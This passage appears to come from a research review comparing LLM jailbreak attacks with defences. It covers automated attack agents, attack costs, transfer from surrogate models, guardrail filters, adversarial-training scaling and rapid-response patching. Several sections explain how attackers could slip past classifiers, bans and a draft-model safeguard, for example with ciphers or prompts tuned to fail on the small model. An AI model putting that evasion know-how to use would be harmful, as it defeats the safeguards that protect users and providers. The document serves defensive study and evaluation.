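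The main target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The test used 40 requests, unseen by the agents, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded 48% of the time, while two independent runs of 100 experiments produced methods that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. In a real attack, the model behind the classifier may still refuse a request that gets past it.

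Agents also developed methods on three unrelated small models, using random strings of tokens as the target output. The best of these methods then succeeded in every test of prompt injection on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist it, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The procedure transferred to the new model, but the text of each attack still had to be found through a fresh search with white-box access to that model.

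The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. With the full library, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its error on a practice task to 0.12, but with only GCG and internet access it got no lower than 2.12. Most of the progress came from recombining and adjusting known methods, and new ideas were rare. The researchers suspect that their set-up limited the agents, which could test an idea only by running a complete attack.

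### Are automated attacks cheap?

Xu and colleagues write that attacks through a public interface are easy to scale and automate, and that language models can generate and refine prompts with little manual effort. But they also conclude that existing techniques "are not yet fully automated", lack diversity and "remain expensive to scale".

The answers are consistent if they refer to different users. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the cheapest attack on Llama 3 costs less than a tenth of a cent per request and the most expensive about 44 cents. Someone who wants one forbidden answer can easily afford either. A tester who wants to run all 13 attacks on 200 requests and ten models would need about 1.5 billion tokens, or $1,500, if the other models cost as much as Llama 3. A company can afford that, but the total grows quickly if it has to repeat the tests for every new model and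 safeguard. Xu and colleagues complain about cost in a passage on systematic testing, so their complaint doesn't show that individual attackers would find the attacks too expensive.

The claim about automation holds up less well today. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers needed only an initial instruction, and the agents in *Claudini* could run without supervision, although people could step in if one got stuck or cheated on the task. Much of the remaining human work in these studies is checking answers, which is a burden for researchers because they have thousands to check, but not for an attacker who has only one.

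Lack of variety is a more lasting problem. In Xu and colleagues' classification, 12 of the 34 attacks produce fewer than ten variants of a prompt for each goal, and only ten produce more than 100. Those ten include all six attacks in the category for prompts written by language models. However, prompts with different wording can still rely on the same ideas. Hagendorff and colleagues found that their attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion named in their instructions and added little of their own. This finding and the shortage of new ideas in *Claudini* suggest that automation has so far produced variants of known attacks much faster than new kinds of attack.

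### Searching on one model, attacking another

Copying a prompt from an open-weight model hides the search from the target's provider. It also changes the cost, and Hong and colleagues list surrogate models as a way to reduce the number of queries. If prompts transfer independently of one another, two costs follow:

messages to the target per success = 1 / transfer rate

search tokens per success = tokens per prompt / transfer rate

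LLM-Adaptive's average transfer rate in Xu and colleagues' tests was 43.4%, so it would need about 2.3 messages to the target per success, after about a million tokens of search. CodeAttacker, which needs no search, would take 5.5 messages and about 5,000 tokens. BON would do poorly on both measures, with 25 messages and about 700,000 tokens. These figures are rough because Xu and colleagues measured token use on one model and transfer rates on three small open models. Several prompts for the same request may also fail together, which would raise the number of messages.

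An attacker can reduce the cost per request further by reusing a template, because a template that works on 50 requests needs to be found only once.

Sending fewer messages matters most when the provider monitors for attacks. Hughes and colleagues' curves apply to an attacker who gets all 10,000 tries, but a provider can notice thousands of scrambled versions of one request and close the account. If each message carried a 2% chance of a ban, an account would have a 13% chance of surviving 100 messages and about a 95% chance of surviving two or three. Bans would therefore stop most Best-of-N attacks early but hardly affect someone who copied a good prompt.

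The 2% is only an illustration. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues measured how many suspicious messages a provider tolerates, or how easily a banned attacker can open another account. Strict bans would also catch some honest users, such as safety researchers, and nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model.

Bans make repeated querying harder, so attackers gain more from developing prompts on other models and transferring them to the target. But prompts built on small open models often fail on the best-protected commercial ones. An attacker whose prompts fail to transfer has to go back to querying the target directly, where the provider can see the attempts.

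## Do defences transfer and scale as well as attacks do?

A filter that sits outside the model can transfer to another model more easily than most attacks can. With the best filter in Wang and colleagues' tests, the average violation rate was 13.5% on Llama 3 8B and 15.6% on Vicuna 13B, although Vicuna was nearly three times as vulnerable without it. The evidence on scale is less encouraging, since *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks succeed more often when attacker and defender both double their compute, at every model size studied.

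### Does defence lag behind attack?

Xu and colleagues write that "defensive efforts lag far behind attacks", based partly on the number and variety of published studies. Their tables list 34 attacks and 20 defences, but these numbers depend on what the reviewers chose to tabulate. Wang and colleagues list 45 guardrails alone, and Correia and colleagues found 88 studies of defences, though these also cover prompt injection. The number of studies also doesn't measure protection, since many weak filters may protect a model less than a single good one.

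Xu and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to cover a wide and changing range of inputs. Hidden State Guard, for example, stopped nearly all attempts that would otherwise have succeeded for 11 of 13 attacks, so an attacker who knows this will use one of the other two.

The argument is weaker for a hosted service, where the attacker can't search for a weakness undisturbed. A harmful request has to get past the input filter, the model's own training and the output filter. The defender needs only one of these layers to work, though they help less if they miss the same attacks. Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker's account, and the provider can fix a weakness once it knows about it.

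How much a quick fix helps also depends on what the attacker wants. Fixing a jailbreak the next day hinders someone who uses it to write thousands of scam messages, but it is too late to stop someone who needed only one dangerous answer.

### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues compared attack and defence directly, using models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Their defence was adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model, trains it to give the right response to the attacked inputs, and repeats the process. Most of the tasks were classification, such as recognising spam, because even very small models can do these well. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack.

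To compare the two sides, they asked how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender trains more. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope s of this relationship means:

attack computing needed ∝ (defence computing)ˢ

With a slope of 1, an attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

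The slope compares how fast attack and defence compute grow rather than the total each side uses. A defender trains a model once, and that training applies to every later input, whereas Howe and colleagues' strongest attack had to search afresh for each input. Defenders could therefore fall behind on this measure and still force attackers to use a lot of compute.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On a film-review task, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest, but on a spam task, a model more than 50 times larger than another was more vulnerable. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given robustness. The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage, though they are extrapolating from models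 far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses Howe and colleagues' data to work out how much defence computing it takes to hold GCG's success rate at or below 10% without lowering the model's accuracy by more than two points. Larger models needed less defence computing as a share of their pretraining computing. This fits the earlier finding, because the share can fall while the total rises. If a model takes 100 times as much computing to pretrain and ten times as much to defend, its defence takes more computing in total but a tenth of the share.

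Spam filters differ greatly from chat assistants, and results on actual jailbreaks are more modest. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that larger ones took more compute to attack but did not become correspondingly harder to jailbreak. The benefit of size also varied with the attack. Some of the extra compute follows directly from model size, because a gradient search runs the target model at every step, and each step takes more compute on a larger model even if the search needs no more steps.

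### Which defences can move to another model?

Xu and colleagues mark ten of their 20 defences as usable with any model. These are the input filters, the output filters, the one system prompt and one method that steers the choice of tokens. All seven defences that train the model are specific to it, although a developer can reuse the training data for the next model. In Correia and colleagues' review, 56 of the 88 studies (63.6%) are model-agnostic, but this figure includes tools that test a model without protecting it.

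A defence that can be installed on a second model may not work there. Wang and colleagues' results show this well, because both models received the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that Llama Guard let through | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Prompts that GradSafe let through | 59.9% | 99.4% |
| Violation rate with no guardrail | 7.8% | 47.4% |
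| Violation rate with Llama Guard on the input | 6.2% | 19.4% |
| Violation rate with GradSafe | 7.7% | 47.1% |

Llama Guard doesn't use the protected model, so it let through the same share of prompts for both models. But it lowered the violation rate by 28 percentage points on Vicuna and by less than two on Llama 3, which was already refusing most of the prompts. GradSafe relies on the protected model's gradients and stopped almost nothing on Vicuna, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Vicuna's weaker safety training. GradientCuff, which also depends on the protected model, lost its advantage against the multi-turn attack X-Teaming on Vicuna.

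System prompts are just as easy to move between models, but their effectiveness depends even more on the model. Xu and colleagues tested the reminder prompt SelfReminder against 13 attacks. On Llama 3, it stopped more than 90% of otherwise successful attempts for nine of the attacks. On Mistral-7B, it stopped fewer than 20% for seven of them. It stopped no Flip or DrAttack attempts on Mistral-7B, but 90% and 100% of them, respectively, on Llama 3.

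A defence against jailbreaks may also fail against other kinds of attack. When Wang and colleagues gave 203 prompt injections to five guardrails built on language models, between 51% and 91% got through. The guardrails carried on classifying rather than following the injected instructions. Many injections contain no request that is harmful in itself, so a filter for harmful content has little to detect.

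Filters and system prompts are easy to add to different models because they are separate from the model, but this also means that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Only the safety training comes with the weights, and the user can weaken that with further training. Cai and colleagues write that filters before and after the model can protect it even from attackers with white-box access. That holds only when somebody else runs the model and the attacker has to go through the filters.

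### Using transfer to catch attacks

If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a tiny one, a defender can try each prompt on the tiny one first. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard on this idea:

1. A draft model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 answers to the user's prompt. Nobody reads them, so they don't have to be good.
2. Llama Guard 2 checks each draft together with the prompt and flags unsafe ones. If the draft model refuses, that also counts against the prompt.
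3. The system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts count against it, which means at least four of the 20.
4. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model, and no filter checks the final answer.

The method works because jailbreaks often lead to a few unsafe drafts, while harmless prompts almost never lead to any. It doesn't need a high transfer rate, because an attack that succeeds on the draft model a quarter of the time would still produce about five unsafe drafts out of 20.

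The better of the two draft models cut the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG and 7.7% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. (Cai and colleagues don't make clear whether these reductions are relative or in percentage points.) GCG's prompts transferred to some small models up to 88% of the time, while AutoDAN's best rate was 53% and most of its rates were below 20%. The safeguard therefore helps most against attacks that transfer well to smaller models.

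It also missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average than a check of the large model's finished answer. But the standard deviation was 44.7%, so that check may well have been better in some of the tests.

| What Llama Guard 2 checks | Harmless prompts accepted | Seconds to reject an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 98% | 0.3–0.4 |
| Prompt and drafts | 98% | 0.4–1.4 |
| Prompt and finished answer | 98–99% | Up to 8.8 on Phi-3, over 334 on Qwen1.5 |

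The time saved looks large because an output check has to wait for the whole answer, in this case a wait of 334 seconds. A commercial service that answers in a few seconds would save much less. For harmless prompts, which make up most traffic, the drafts lengthened the response time by 0.59%.

The false alarm rate is less certain than the table suggests. Cai and colleagues' main results give 98% accuracy on harmless prompts at the 15% threshold, but their appendix gives 95% at 20%, even though the higher threshold should block fewer prompts. The test prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge questions, so they don't show how often the safeguard blocks harmless questions that sound dangerous. Even a 2% false alarm rate would be far higher than the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's later classifiers refused in production.

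The defence's main weakness is that it misses jailbreaks the draft model can't understand. The draft model answers them with harmless or meaningless drafts, so they pass the check and reach the large model, whose answer nobody inspects. Encoded requests would probably get through this way, because Hong and colleagues found that even models with 8 billion parameters often misread them. Transfer also varied by subject. Prompts about hacking and violence often transferred well, while those about fraud, illegal drugs and cyberbullying generally did worse.

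An attacker who knew about the safeguard could search for prompts that work on the large model and fail on the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't test it. Their argument applies to searches that use gradients from both models, not to an attacker who writes in a cipher. An operator could add an output filter to catch these cases, but the filter would add the delay that the drafts were meant to avoid.

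### Attacking one's own model

Defenders can use automated attacks too. They can add the successful prompts to the training data, or keep them as a fixed regression test to run on every new version and check that old vulnerabilities haven't returned. They can also use them to update a filter soon after a new jailbreak appears.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well patching works. They took one successful example of each of six attack types and had a language model write 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on the imitations and on harmless prompts. The filter protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B in turn.

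The patch cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new prompts of the same types and by 93.6% for variants the filter had not seen, such as a different cipher or a longer version of the prompt. If half of all attempts had worked before, 0.2% of the first group and 3.2% of the second would still work. A list of text patterns written and refined by a language model did nearly as well on the original types but much worse on the variants. The number of imitations made a large difference, while using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains.

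Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. That result makes the method look a little better than it is, because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, and the filter had probably not seen that collection before.

These figures are impressive for one example per attack, but the researchers fixed the variants in advance, so nobody was revising prompts to get past the patched filter. They also assumed that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and the attack keeps working until the provider does. Patching a hosted service also does not protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

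Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones depends on how new they are.

| What is new | What the defender trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful requests | HarmBench requests (Xu and colleagues) | Violation rate fell by 26 points on fresh requests, against 28 on HarmBench itself |
| A variant of a known attack | Imitations of one example per type (Peng, Michael and colleagues) | Success fell by 93.6% |
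| A stronger kind of attack | Random strings of tokens (*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*) | No model of any size held GCG to a 10% success rate |

The last result suggests that training only on attacks that need little compute is risky. Random strings and GCG's strings look similar to a person, but GCG selects each token to make the attack work, and training on random strings did not prepare models for GCG. Howe and colleagues found that larger models' protection often transfers to a modified attack better than smaller models' does, but not reliably to a different attack. Anthropic's classifiers, which did hold up against unfamiliar strategies, learn from written principles. These may generalise better than examples of particular attacks, though no experiment here compares the two directly.

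### What the reviews recommend

The reviews from 2025 and 2026 agree on much of their advice, but the experiments behind it are uneven.

| Recommendation | Made by | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model's internal values | Xu and colleagues | Good results on two models, but no test against attackers who know about the monitoring |
| Combine safety training, system prompts and filters | Xu and colleagues, Correia and colleagues | Neither review tested the combination |
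| Check the answer along with the prompt | Wang and colleagues | WildGuard blocked under 5% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with over 10% when it checked only the prompt |
| Keep attacking the model automatically and retrain it | Xu and colleagues | Not tested in the review; the patching experiment supports part of it |
| Monitor use after release | Xu and colleagues, Correia and colleagues | None in the SoKs' experiments |
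| Have a person approve an agent's sensitive actions | Correia and colleagues | Drawn from general security principles |

Reviewers support combining defences more widely than any other advice, but it has been tested directly the least. Correia and colleagues note that commercial systems often use safety training, instructions and filters together, so the companies that run them presumably have relevant data. Researchers would have to run the same attacks with each kind of defence switched on and off to measure how much it contributes. Xu and colleagues propose evaluating such combinations as future work.

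Xu and colleagues also want public benchmarks that keep adding new attacks and record consistency, transfer and cost as well as success rates. These would help with comparisons, but a single overall score can mislead. Wang and colleagues ranked their 13 guardrail configurations by an equally weighted average of two security measures, delay, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard came first, although it let through 60% of attack attempts. GuardReasoner, used as an input filter, had the lowest violation rate but came last because it is slow and needs a lot of memory.
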